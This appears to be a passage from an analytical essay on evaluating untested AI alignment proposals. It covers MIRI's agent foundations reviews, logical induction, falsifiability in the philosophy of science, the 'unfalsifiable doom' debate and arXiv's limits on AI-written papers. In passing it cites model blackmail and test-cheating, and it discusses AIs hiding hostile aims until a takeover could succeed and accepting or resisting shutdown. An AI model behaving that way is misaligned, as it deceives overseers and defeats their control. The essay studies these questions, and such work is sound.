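MIRI also had a more general explanation for why reviewers might be unimpressed. Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in an email, which Soares published with his own comments, that any technique people can use in a safe AI will probably have a very simple core. It might take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Yudkowsky thought a difficult proof was more often a sign that MIRI was still confused. He valued crisp statements of open problems, and thought even a failed proposal for making an AI indifferent to being switched off was progress.

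Soares made the related argument that some deep problems might be badly suited to the usual methods of computer science without being especially hard. He thought MIRI's most interesting results had come from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". A reviewer who uses the usual methods may see only that such results were easy to reach.

Open Philanthropy's question about difficulty measures a researcher's technical skill reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of an idea's value. The theorem in the original debate proposal was very easy to prove, yet it started a research programme that has lasted eight years. A reviewer who scored it by how long a graduate student would need to derive it would have given it a very low mark.

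However, trivial ideas look simple too. If MIRI expects cool reviews whether or not it has made progress, then cool reviews reveal little either way. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a cool review if the progress is real and a 90% chance if it is not. Someone who starts at even odds and then reads one cool review should still think the progress is real with probability

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.9} \approx 0.47$$

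Open Philanthropy recognised the difficulty. It reported that MIRI had predicted reviewers would be unenthusiastic in either case unless they had time for much more discussion, but Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking them. A better test of a simple idea is whether it leads to something that people can value without sharing its authors' intuitions. That test came within months for the two preprints.

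### Logical induction

The fifth result came from Garrabrant's attempt to combine the strengths of the two preprints. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising those probabilities. The paper's standard for doing this well is based on an imaginary stock market, where each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. The program counts as a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

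If the program kept pricing shares in statements of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell it one share for each such digit. The trader would collect 20 cents every time and pay out $1 when the digit was a 7, about one time in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents a share. Over enough digits, the profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices cannot permit unlimited profit of this kind, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

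The same reasoning explains why the program's prices come to reflect logical relations between statements. Suppose it charges 60 cents for "this computation outputs 3" and 60 cents for "this computation outputs 4". A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and will owe at most $1, because the two statements cannot both be true. To stop traders from repeating this trade forever, the program has to learn to keep the two prices from totaling more than $1, often long before the computation finishes. One rule therefore produces both the statistical patterns of *Asymptotic Convergence* and the logical relations of *Inductive Coherence*.

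MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists further consequences. If a brilliant mathematician's conjectures keep turning out to be true, a logical inductor will start to give new ones high probabilities before it can check them. It can also handle statements about itself, including those for which a definite answer would create a paradox. For a series of statements of the form "my probability for this is below 50%", its probabilities stay extremely close to 50% and fall on either side in a way that no efficient method can predict.

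The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use, and MIRI presented it as a theory of ideal reasoning. Many of its guarantees concern the long run, so the adviser's objection to *Inductive Coherence* still applies: a system that eventually reasons well may reason badly when it has to act. MIRI was only cautiously optimistic that logical induction would help with alignment problems.

Mathematicians and computer scientists quickly noticed MIRI's paper on logical induction. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016), a post on the mathematics blog n-Category Café, presented it as an answer to "fundamental questions" about how to judge probabilities for mathematical statements. A MIRI newsletter (2016) also mentions a discussion on Shtetl-Optimized, computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. This interest was in the mathematics, and is little evidence of whether the result would make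 AI safer.

### One favourable review and $3.75 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had planned to wait two years before reassessing MIRI in depth, but it renewed and increased its support sooner, largely because of one very positive review of logical induction.

The anonymous reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding, as did at least one of the funder's close advisers. The funder had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical because of its advisers' opinions on balance, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less about seeming to endorse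 MIRI too strongly, since it had by then made several other grants in the area.

About a year later, a commenter posting as Dunja criticised this reasoning on the EA Forum. The new grant was more than seven times the size of the first but had a much shorter public explanation. Dunja objected that the grant rested on a single anonymous reviewer instead of a panel, that the funder had not invited competing research groups to apply, and that no peer-reviewed journal had published *Logical Induction*. When Dunja asked how the funder had evaluated MIRI, the funder replied that it lacked permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning.

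The complaint about secrecy is hard to answer. In 2016 anyone could read the reviews and decide whether the criticisms were fair, as Soares did at length, but in 2017 outsiders had to trust the funder's account of one expert's enthusiasm. The complaint about publication is weaker. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, appeared in conference proceedings, and a journal's acceptance would not have settled whether the work was relevant to AI safety.

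Relying on one reviewer is more defensible for a funder than for a journal. Open Philanthropy already knew that the average opinion was unfavourable. It wanted to know whether the work had a small chance of being extremely valuable, and strong support from one well-qualified person is relevant to that, though the funder said it would not normally make such a grant for this reason alone. Studies of grant review do suggest that a single opinion is unreliable, and a funder that keeps looking for an outstanding researcher who likes a project may eventually find one by luck.

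After the 2016 verdict, Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI's research record, bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next evaluation of MIRI's research would be no more favourable. Lewis lost the bet when the grant was made, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity to receive the money. But the bet was about the funder's opinion, which had changed without any new evidence that agent foundations would work on a real AI.

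### What became of the agenda

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put most of its effort into a different, engineering-heavy research programme, which Soares said in 2020 had "largely failed". He was describing that programme, though his remark can be mistaken for a verdict on agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale.

In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that researchers, including its own, had made little progress on aligning AI smarter than people, relative to what was needed. It now considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time, and made policy and public communication its priorities. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more capable than some of its staff expected. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) was warning that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

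In mid-2024 MIRI closed its agent foundations team. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for over a month and had set up a donation page. In a comment on a MIRI newsletter (2024), an employee wrote that the leadership no longer had enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee still thought it did more good than harm. Another commenter reported that a new network for several former MIRI researchers had raised little money.

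Another employee was much more positive in a comment on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), calling the team "a slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That is an insider's opinion, but the work has continued, for example in Demski's paper for the ODYSSEY proceedings.

These events support part of the 2016 verdict. The advisers had said that the agenda was least likely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI soon, and MIRI turned away from alignment research largely because it came to expect very capable AI too soon for such research to pay off. But these events do not settle whether agent foundations would be valuable if researchers had several more decades, which the advisers had been less sure about and nobody has been able to test.

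### How the Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects

The UK-led Alignment Project could not have given every applicant the attention that MIRI received. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Assessors shortlisted 101 of them, at most about one in eight, and 60 of those received grants. Most of the selection therefore took place at the first stage, on the basis of short outlines. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions.

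Applicants to the Alignment Project had to explain how their research would make AI safer, and the project's staff helped them improve that explanation before expert reviewers and a moderation board studied the full proposals. Dewey had spent much of his 100 hours trying to get such an explanation from MIRI.

The criteria would probably have suited MIRI's agenda less well than many other agendas. UK AISI asks for originality beyond incremental improvement, which agent foundations could offer, but it also asks for tangible outputs, a realistic timetable, and some thought about the needs of industry or regulators. Theoretical work was still eligible, and the winners include economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. LawZero also won a grant to turn parts of Scientist AI, an untested design, into components that researchers can examine.

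## Is an untested proposal an unfalsifiable one?

A funder can reasonably pay for research on a design like Scientist AI before anyone has built it, but has much less reason to do so if no possible result could count against the design. Critics of alignment theory often suspect that it has this problem, and they call it unfalsifiable. The term comes from a long philosophical debate about what separates science from non-science, known as the demarcation problem. Few philosophers now think falsifiability alone can answer that question, but it is still useful for judging particular claims.

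### Popper's criterion

Karl Popper began working on the problem as a young man in Vienna. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler could presumably now add this case to that experience.

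Popper concluded that Adler could have explained any behaviour with his theory. If a man pushed a child into the water to drown it, Adler could say that he felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime. Adler could give the same explanation for a man who died trying to save the child, except that this man needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper came to see this constant fit, which impressed Adler's admirers, as the theory's weakness.

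Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would look slightly out of place, and astronomers could check this by photographing them during an eclipse. If the 1919 photographs had clearly shown no shift, they would have refuted the theory. Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if it could conflict with some conceivable observation.

An untested proposal can be falsifiable, because falsifiability only requires that some possible observation would contradict it. Nobody has to have made that observation, or even have the equipment to make it. But the proposal's supporters can later make it unfalsifiable by adding a new assumption whenever a prediction fails. Popper wanted researchers to agree beforehand which results would refute a theory. Vaccaro similarly wants researchers to commit to their plans before running experiments with AI agents.

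Popper thought unfalsifiable ideas could still have value. He believed that nearly all scientific theories had grown out of untestable myths, and that much of what Freud and Adler said might one day become part of a testable psychology. He objected to their claim that clinical observations already confirmed their theories.

### Which assumption to blame

A failed prediction is often less decisive than Popper's eclipse example suggests, for reasons the physicist Pierre Duhem had already explained. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem discusses Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Many people thought this disproved the projectile hypothesis. Duhem pointed out that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water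 and air attract or repel the projectiles, and that physicists could probably have kept the hypothesis by changing those assumptions.

Suppose that a proposal $H$ and its side assumptions $A$ together imply an observation $O$. If $O$ fails to appear, logic allows only the conclusion

$$\neg(H \land A), \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad \neg H \lor \neg A$$

When an experiment contradicts a prediction, at least one assumption behind it is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take a patient apart to diagnose him the way a watchmaker can take apart a watch.

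The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to all human knowledge, so that even a law of logic might have to change. Philosophers often combine the two arguments into the Duhem-Quine thesis. In *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci considers only Duhem's version relevant to falsification, because scientists trying to save a theory normally adjust something closely related to it.

Debate illustrates Duhem's difficulty. When Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, a supporter of debate could have blamed the length of the debates, the skill of the debaters or the choice of questions, and any of these might have been the real reason. But a supporter who always blamed such factors would be doing what Popper objected to, which is protecting a theory from every possible refutation.

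### Lakatos on repairs and excuses

The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to distinguish a reasonable repair to a theory from an excuse. He thought that scientists rarely abandon a theory because one fact contradicts it, and that they are right not to. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, looked for another planet, and found Neptune.

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) judges a whole research programme over time. A programme has a "hard core" of ideas that its members refuse to give up, and side assumptions that they are willing to change. It is progressive if the changes lead to surprising new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they are made only to explain facts already known. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction after the event.

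The later experiments on debate look at least partly progressive by this standard. Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judges, which makes sense if debate helps most when debaters know something that judges do not. If so, debate should also help less when nothing is hidden, and Kenton's 2024 results were consistent with this. But the repair also narrowed the claim. The 2018 proposal was meant for judges who cannot understand an AI's answer, and hiding a text from a capable reader only roughly imitates that.

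Lakatos had an equivalent standard for work that makes no predictions about the physical world. He accepted a change of problem if the new one was more interesting, but objected when researchers ended up solving only problems that they had created themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he applied this standard to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence can partly confirm a scientific theory. Carnap solved one sub-problem after another and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

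A sceptic could make the same complaint about theoretical work on debate, since the repaired protocols apply to limited classes of questions. Barnes came close to making it when she pointed out that prover-estimator debate did not solve the examples in her 2020 post. In the theorists' defence, the problem of obfuscated arguments arose in practice, when people used such arguments in debates about physics.

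Agent foundations is more open to the charge of being unfalsifiable. The conflict between the algorithms in MIRI's two preprints mattered mainly to people already working on the programme. Logical induction resolved that conflict and led to several other results that MIRI had not been aiming for, so the mathematics was progressing. It is much less clear that MIRI was getting closer to its original goal of safe AI.

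Despite his reputation for tolerance, Lakatos wrote that journal editors should refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that research foundations should refuse them money. He thought a researcher could still rationally continue such a programme in private, as long as he admitted its poor record. In the radio talk, however, Lakatos asked for leniency towards new programmes, which might take decades to produce a successful prediction.

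It is hard to tell a young programme from a failing one. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit Lakatos's standards were merely "verbal ornaments", because any bad patch might come before a long period of success. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not ordering researchers to leave them, and that taking a risk is rational for anyone who is honest about it. This is a good answer for a researcher but less helpful to an editor or funder, who has to decide now. Lakatos conceded that such decisions need common sense and should be open to appeal.

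### Laudan's objection and two replies

Laudan (1983) argued in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* that philosophers should stop looking for a line between science and everything else. He thought a useful criterion must include everything that is clearly science and exclude everything that clearly is not, and that no existing criterion did both. By Popper's standard, for example, flat-Earthers, astrologers and Bigfoot hunters would all be scientific if they named an observation that would change their minds.

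Requiring claims to be well tested does not separate science from non-science either. Carpenters have good evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, though nobody calls carpentry a science, and some scientific theories have far less evidence behind them. Laudan asked whether a scientist stops doing science when he discusses a conjecture that nobody has tested or yet knows how to test well, and he plainly thought not. Many alignment proposals are such conjectures.

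Laudan added that people usually propose such criteria to discredit particular opponents, as Popper did with Marx and Freud. He thought the word "unscientific" expresses only disapproval, and that people should ask instead whether a claim is well supported by evidence or likely to lead to further discoveries.

Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry edited a book of replies about 30 years later. The book was followed by a renaissance in the subject, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. In his chapter, Pigliucci accepts that no short list of conditions defines science, but he denies that this makes the distinction useless. People know what a game is even though no short list defines one. Most games have a winner, for example, but solitaire need not.

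Pigliucci suggests placing fields on two scales, one for the quality of their theory and one for their evidence. Particle physics does well on both, astrology does badly on both, and string theory has sophisticated mathematics but so far no new evidence. On these scales logical induction would be close to string theory, while the research on scheming that Summerfield and colleagues criticised would have more data and weaker theory. Pigliucci admits that any exact measurement would be controversial. But even two rough ratings are more useful to an author than the word "unscientific", because they show what the work lacks.

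Boudry's chapter argues that Laudan confused two disputes, one about the boundaries between fields such as physics and philosophy, and the other about whether a claim deserves to be taken seriously. Little depends on the first. Conference organisers may need to know whether a paper on functional decision theory belongs to computer science or philosophy, but the answer will not help its reviewers decide whether the theory is any good.

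### Recommending work without believing it

Laudan's two questions can have different answers, since an idea may lead to discoveries before there is much evidence that it is true. In his 1977 book *Progress and Its Problems*, he had argued that scientists may reasonably accept one theory while working on another that is solving problems faster. In the early nineteenth century, for instance, chemists took an interest in John Dalton's atomic theory more for its promise than for its achievements.

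Later philosophers have tried to explain what makes a hypothesis promising. Nyrup argues in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit* that a hypothesis's power to explain the facts is mainly a reason to investigate it. This avoids a difficulty with the popular view that scientists should believe a hypothesis if it would explain the facts better than its rivals, since it is hard to see why a good explanation should be likely to be true just because it is good. For example, in 2019 the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* was a good reason to look for AI systems that learn the wrong goal, even for readers who doubted that they would find any.

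In *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, Šešelja and Straßer (2014) propose judging a young theory by its "potential coherence", which covers whether it is consistent, how closely its parts are connected, how much it explains, and whether it contains a programme for further work. A reviewer can assess all of these by reading. When Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory, he worried mainly about the theory's consistency. He also rejected the paper's advice, but he recommended that the journal let them revise and resubmit it.

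Whether an idea is worth pursuing also depends on who would pursue it and why. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer say in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that it is rational for Y to pursue X if doing so serves a set of goals Z. A mathematician who wants a theory of ideal reasoning could have good reason to work on logical induction even if a safety funder has better uses for its money.

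Costs matter too. *Rationally warranted promise* proposes weighing an idea's costs and benefits in terms of theoretical virtues such as coherence and explanatory power. A simpler version uses money. Suppose a reviewer gives one project a 10% chance of success at a cost of $2 million, and another a 1% chance at a cost of $50,000. If success would be equally valuable in both cases, the reviewer can compare the chance of success that a million dollars would buy:

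$$\frac{10\%}{2} = 5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1\%}{0.05} = 20\%$$

The reviewer should fund the cheap project first, even while believing that it will almost certainly fail. The size of the danger from AI does not affect this comparison, because the same enormous benefit can be claimed for every project that might prevent a catastrophe. But the result depends on a difference in probability that no reviewer can reliably judge. If the cheap project's true chance of success is 0.2% instead of 1%, its figure falls to 4% and the reviewer should fund the other project first.

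### String theory as a precedent

Physicists have argued for decades about a theory they cannot test. In string theory, the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, and gravity and the other forces all follow from one framework. The strings would probably become visible only at energies about a thousand trillion times those of the largest particle accelerator. Many physicists nevertheless trust the theory, and the philosopher Richard Dawid set out to explain why in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). He identified three arguments that do not depend on testing the theory itself:

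- Physicists have searched hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one.
- Earlier theories from the same tradition earned similar trust before anyone could test them, and later succeeded. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, and detected it in 2012.
- The theory has explained things that it was not designed to explain. Physicists first developed it to describe the force inside atomic nuclei, then found that it contained a particle with the properties they expected of a carrier of gravity.

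Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger later used probability theory to show how a failed search for alternatives can support a theory. Suppose there is a 50% chance that few alternatives exist, in which case the theory has a 50% chance of being true, and a 50% chance that many exist, in which case it has a 5% chance. Overall it starts with a 27.5% chance. Now suppose that a thorough search would find nothing 80% of the time if there are few alternatives, and 20% of the time if there are many. After such a search finds nothing, the chance that there are few alternatives rises to 80%, and the chance that the theory is true rises to

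$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.41$$

In *Nature* in 2014, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk accused Dawid of changing the standard for accepting a theory. They argued that mathematical conclusions need not apply to the real world and that experiments had refuted many beautiful theories, including the steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning. They thought the question to ask a string theorist was what evidence would persuade him to give up the theory. Dawid can answer that he never claimed his arguments were as good as an experiment, but physicists who accept such arguments as confirmation have less reason to keep looking for a test.

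The argument from a failed search is weak in alignment because there are many rival proposals, including debate, Scientist AI and guaranteed safe AI, and few people have spent long looking for others. A casual search is likely to find nothing either way. If the chances in the calculation were 95% and 90% instead of 80% and 20%, the theory's probability would rise only from 27.5% to about 28%.

Alignment also has no track record like that of particle physics. The coin game supported *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but people soon found a serious problem with debate. Nobody has yet used a theoretical proposal to control an AI more capable than humans. Researchers could build a track record by systematically checking old proposals, though it would take years.

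Of Dawid's three arguments, the argument from unexpected explanations is the most promising for alignment. The unplanned consequences of logical induction are a reason to take it seriously as a theory of ideal reasoning, but they are hardly evidence that it would make a real AI safer.

Some alignment claims that are untestable now may soon become testable, because AI companies keep building more capable systems. String theorists have no similar prospect, since nobody is about to build an accelerator a thousand trillion times more powerful. But a false belief in a safety method is more likely to hurt people than a false belief in string theory. Dawid's arguments could justify more research on an alignment proposal, but nobody should rely on them when deciding whether to release a powerful AI.

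### Four kinds of alignment claim

One proposal can make several claims that differ in what could refute them, so calling the whole proposal unfalsifiable is seldom accurate.

**Claims a counterexample can refute.** The off-switch game's argument that a robot would accept shutdown is one of these, and Carey found counterexamples to it. Popper's criterion, which concerns observations, does not cover this sort of refutation. Lakatos, who had first worked on the philosophy of mathematics, studied it in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his main example, a conjecture about solids with flat faces. If $V$, $E$ and $F$ are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, then

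$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so the formula gives 2. But a picture frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Mathematicians can respond by restricting the formula to solids without holes. If they kept excluding every exception this way, they would eventually be claiming only that the formula holds for the solids it holds for.

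Alignment theorists restrict their claims in the same way. The off-switch result requires the robot's model of human goals to be good enough, and the theorem on prover-estimator debate requires a true claim to have a stable argument. These conditions are legitimate because critics can check them separately, for instance by looking for important questions that have no stable argument. If the theorists had said only that debate works whenever an honest debater can win, no counterexample would have been possible.

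**Claims testable on present models.** Supporters of debate expect a critic to stop an AI from learning to fool a weaker judge, and Kenton and colleagues' training runs could have refuted that. The critic largely succeeded, but only when the length of its responses was limited. That limit was a repair in Lakatos's sense, and it would look less like an excuse if it led to a correct prediction about another judge, for example that people swayed by long speeches also judge better when critics have to be brief.

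The main claim for Scientist AI is that it would remain without goals of its own even when much more capable than people. The claim is falsifiable because an observation could refute it, but nobody can make that observation until more capable systems exist. Scientists have coped with similar delays. According to Lakatos, André-Marie Ampère published a theory of electromagnetism "Unequivocally Deduced from Experiment" and admitted at the end that some of the experiments had never taken place, because the instruments did not exist. Halley's comet returned as predicted, but only after Halley and Newton had died.

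An astronomer can publish a failed prediction, but the users of a failed Scientist AI might be unable to report the failure. Critics therefore need evidence before such a system is used, and LawZero's work on separate components could supply some. If a component developed goals in a small system, that would count against the design, although its supporters might blame the small system instead. If the component developed no goals, the claim about a much more capable system would still be open.

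Developers often say that they can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aircraft safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing whatever goes wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) defends this view, pointing out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That claim about past models is testable, but the prediction that the approach will keep working can become impossible to refute, because supporters can treat good behaviour as evidence that the fixes worked and bad behaviour as the next thing to fix. They could make the prediction falsifiable by naming a result that would change their minds, such as a dangerous behaviour that kept returning in more capable models after developers thought they had removed it.

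A claim of this last kind may be true, and an author can often fix it by adding a sentence. Until then, good results give little reason to believe it, because its supporters would have kept believing it even if the results had been bad. It doesn't meet the Alignment Journal's requirement that an argument be "precise enough to be wrong", but a claim about a future system can.

### The charge against stories of doom

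Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, wrote their essay to accuse others of making unfalsifiable claims. They begin by noting that their critics say Mechanize's work will destroy the world. They criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop strange aims and kill everyone once it is powerful enough.

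Barnett and colleagues complain that the book relies on parables instead of evidence. They accept that nobody can be expected to produce an actual hostile superintelligence. But they consider the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about such a system and not about earlier ones. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, and have always said afterwards that their theory was compatible with them.

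In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by present models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the kind of thing that a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail and cheat, so the examples fit a theory of human-like drives better. This is a good objection, because to support their theory Yudkowsky and Soares need behaviour that alien drives would make likely and human-like drives would not.

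Barnett and colleagues are less fair about friendly behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's assurances that it is friendly are "not very much evidence", because developers trained it to give them. Barnett and colleagues compare this view to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to work wants to poison everyone. The comparison leaves out the training, since nobody has repeatedly trained the colleague to seem generous.

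Bad behaviour can reasonably be given more weight than good behaviour because it is rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model with hostile aims would behave well in 97% of conversations and a harmless one in 99%. Someone who starts at even odds should think hostile aims 49% likely after one good conversation, but 75% likely after one bad one. Good behaviour still adds up. After 100 good conversations in a row, if they were independent, the chance of hostile aims would fall from 50% to about 11%.

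The conversations may not be independent, though, because a model that was hiding its aims would try to behave well in all of them. In the annotated reply *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reader known as S.K. makes the related point that AIs might not attempt a takeover unless they knew they could succeed. If hostile and harmless models would both behave perfectly until then, no number of friendly conversations could distinguish them. Present behaviour could then neither refute the theory nor support it. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot use blackmail as evidence for their theory unless they accept that less blackmail than the theory predicts would be evidence against it.

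S.K. also calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that affects how people see the argument but not whether it applies to reality. Metaphors don't change whether the argument is true, but they can hide its premises, and a critic can't test premises they can't identify. Under a copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the EA Forum, a commenter objected to the insistence that only empirical evidence counts. Reasoning can count too, as it does in Carey's counterexamples, but the analogy between evolution and AI training, which is central to the book, is not a proof. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution can shape a brain only through its genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so developers should have much finer control over an AI's goals.

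Other defenders reply that the charge of unfalsifiability applies to both sides. If an optimist and a pessimist expect the same things from every AI until one can take over, nothing before then can refute either. Barnett and colleagues avoid this to some extent by predicting a long period in which AIs can resist control in some situations but not others, giving people time to notice and correct problems. If that period occurs and is manageable, it will be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whereas a sudden jump in capability would count against Barnett and colleagues.

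Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar complaint about "P(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could repeat his sums. By contrast, there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity to count. A forecaster's predictions about events along the way can still be checked, but a P(doom) given alone cannot.

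These disputes are all about how dangerous AI is, and they have little bearing on whether a particular remedy would work. The correctness of the theorem on prover-estimator debate doesn't depend on the chance of catastrophe, so a reviewer who finds *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unfalsifiable has no reason to mark the theorem down. Similarly, a convincing argument that AI is dangerous doesn't make Scientist AI more likely to stay without goals. However, a view about the danger does affect how to interpret some tests of a remedy. Anyone who thinks that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's aims should give it equally little weight as evidence that a new training method works.

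## How AI-written papers and AI reviewers change the task

An author with a language model can write a proposal in minutes, but a reviewer needs hours of careful reading to work out what could refute it. This affects all reviewers, and is probably worst for those who judge untested proposals. A suspicious reviewer of an experiment can ask for the data and run the code again. A purely conceptual proposal consists only of text, so reviewers used to rely partly on how well it was written. A long, clear paper was weak evidence that somebody had spent weeks thinking about the subject. A model can now produce an equally long and clear paper about an idea that its author has barely considered.

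Polished writing was never a reliable sign of quality, and Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clear writing made NeurIPS reviewers more confident. But readers who can no longer use polish to decide what to read need another way, and the easiest is to look at the author's name.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models this choice. A reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a given author's paper is correct, $V$ the value of using a correct result, $D$ the damage from using a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking beats ignoring when $\rho V \geq c$, and it beats trusting when $(1-\rho)D \geq c$. Readers therefore check only papers by authors for whom

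$$\frac{c}{V} \leq \rho \leq 1 - \frac{c}{D}$$

Suppose $V = 1$ and $D = 2$. If the time needed to check a paper is worth 0.2, readers check authors whose papers are right between 20% and 90% of the time. If it is worth 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%. Once it is worth two thirds, readers check nobody, trust every author whose papers are right more than about 67% of the time, and ignore the rest. Making papers easier to write raises the value of that time because more papers compete for the same hours of attention.

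A journal can ignore a paper by desk-rejecting it, or trust it by accepting it on its author's reputation. Kuhle cites a 2022 experiment in which Huber and colleagues varied the author's name on a single paper. When referees saw only the name of the junior author, 65% of them recommended rejection. That fell to 48% with no name on the paper, and to 23% when the only name was that of the other author, a Nobel laureate.

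The trend reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking papers faster than the effort of writing them. Kuhle assumes that every paper takes the same effort to check, but AI and proof software have helped much more with checking theorems than with checking arguments about systems nobody has built. Unknown researchers who prove theorems may therefore find it easier to get their papers read, while those who propose conceptual designs may find it harder.

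### arXiv's rule on position papers

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that it would consider review articles and position papers in computer science only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference, and that authors must send proof of acceptance. Language models had made review articles easy to produce. According to 404 Media, arXiv said it was getting hundreds of them a month, most "little more than annotated bibliographies".

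arXiv described this as stricter enforcement, since it had never officially accepted either type and had only let moderators make exceptions. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology, as The Decoder reports. Other subject areas may adopt the same practice if they get a similar flood.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that for about three months from November 2025 it turned away papers about AI models and "theories about the future of AI" to reduce its moderators' workload. It still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, case by case.

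arXiv has since added more limits. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, where an academic email address had previously been enough, according to Gault (2026). In May it introduced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence that they did not check AI-generated text, such as invented references or placeholder data. After the ban, they can post only work that a peer-reviewed venue has accepted, as Tay explains.

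On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they led to almost 9,000 support requests. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that volunteer moderators' hours now determine how much science enters the record. The limit hardly matters to a theorist who writes one long paper a year. The endorsement rule is a bigger obstacle for somebody with no academic contacts.

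It is doubtful that the 2025 rule targeted the right papers. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used titles and abstracts to separate review and position papers from other computer science papers. They estimated that 21.4% of the review and position papers contained AI-generated text, compared with 14.0% of the rest. But there were so many more of the other papers that they included almost six times as many papers with AI-generated text. The rule also affects some subjects far more than others. Review and position papers made up 49.2% of the Computers and Society category, 15.8% of the AI category and 5.7% of the machine learning category.

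Elazar and Antoniak estimated what the rule could remove, using mostly papers posted before it was announced, so their figures don't show what moderators have done since. The figures also aren't much of a guide to conceptual papers, because Elazar and Antoniak built and tested their classifier on papers containing words like "survey" or "experimental", and many conceptual papers contain neither.

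### Whether a conceptual alignment paper is a position paper

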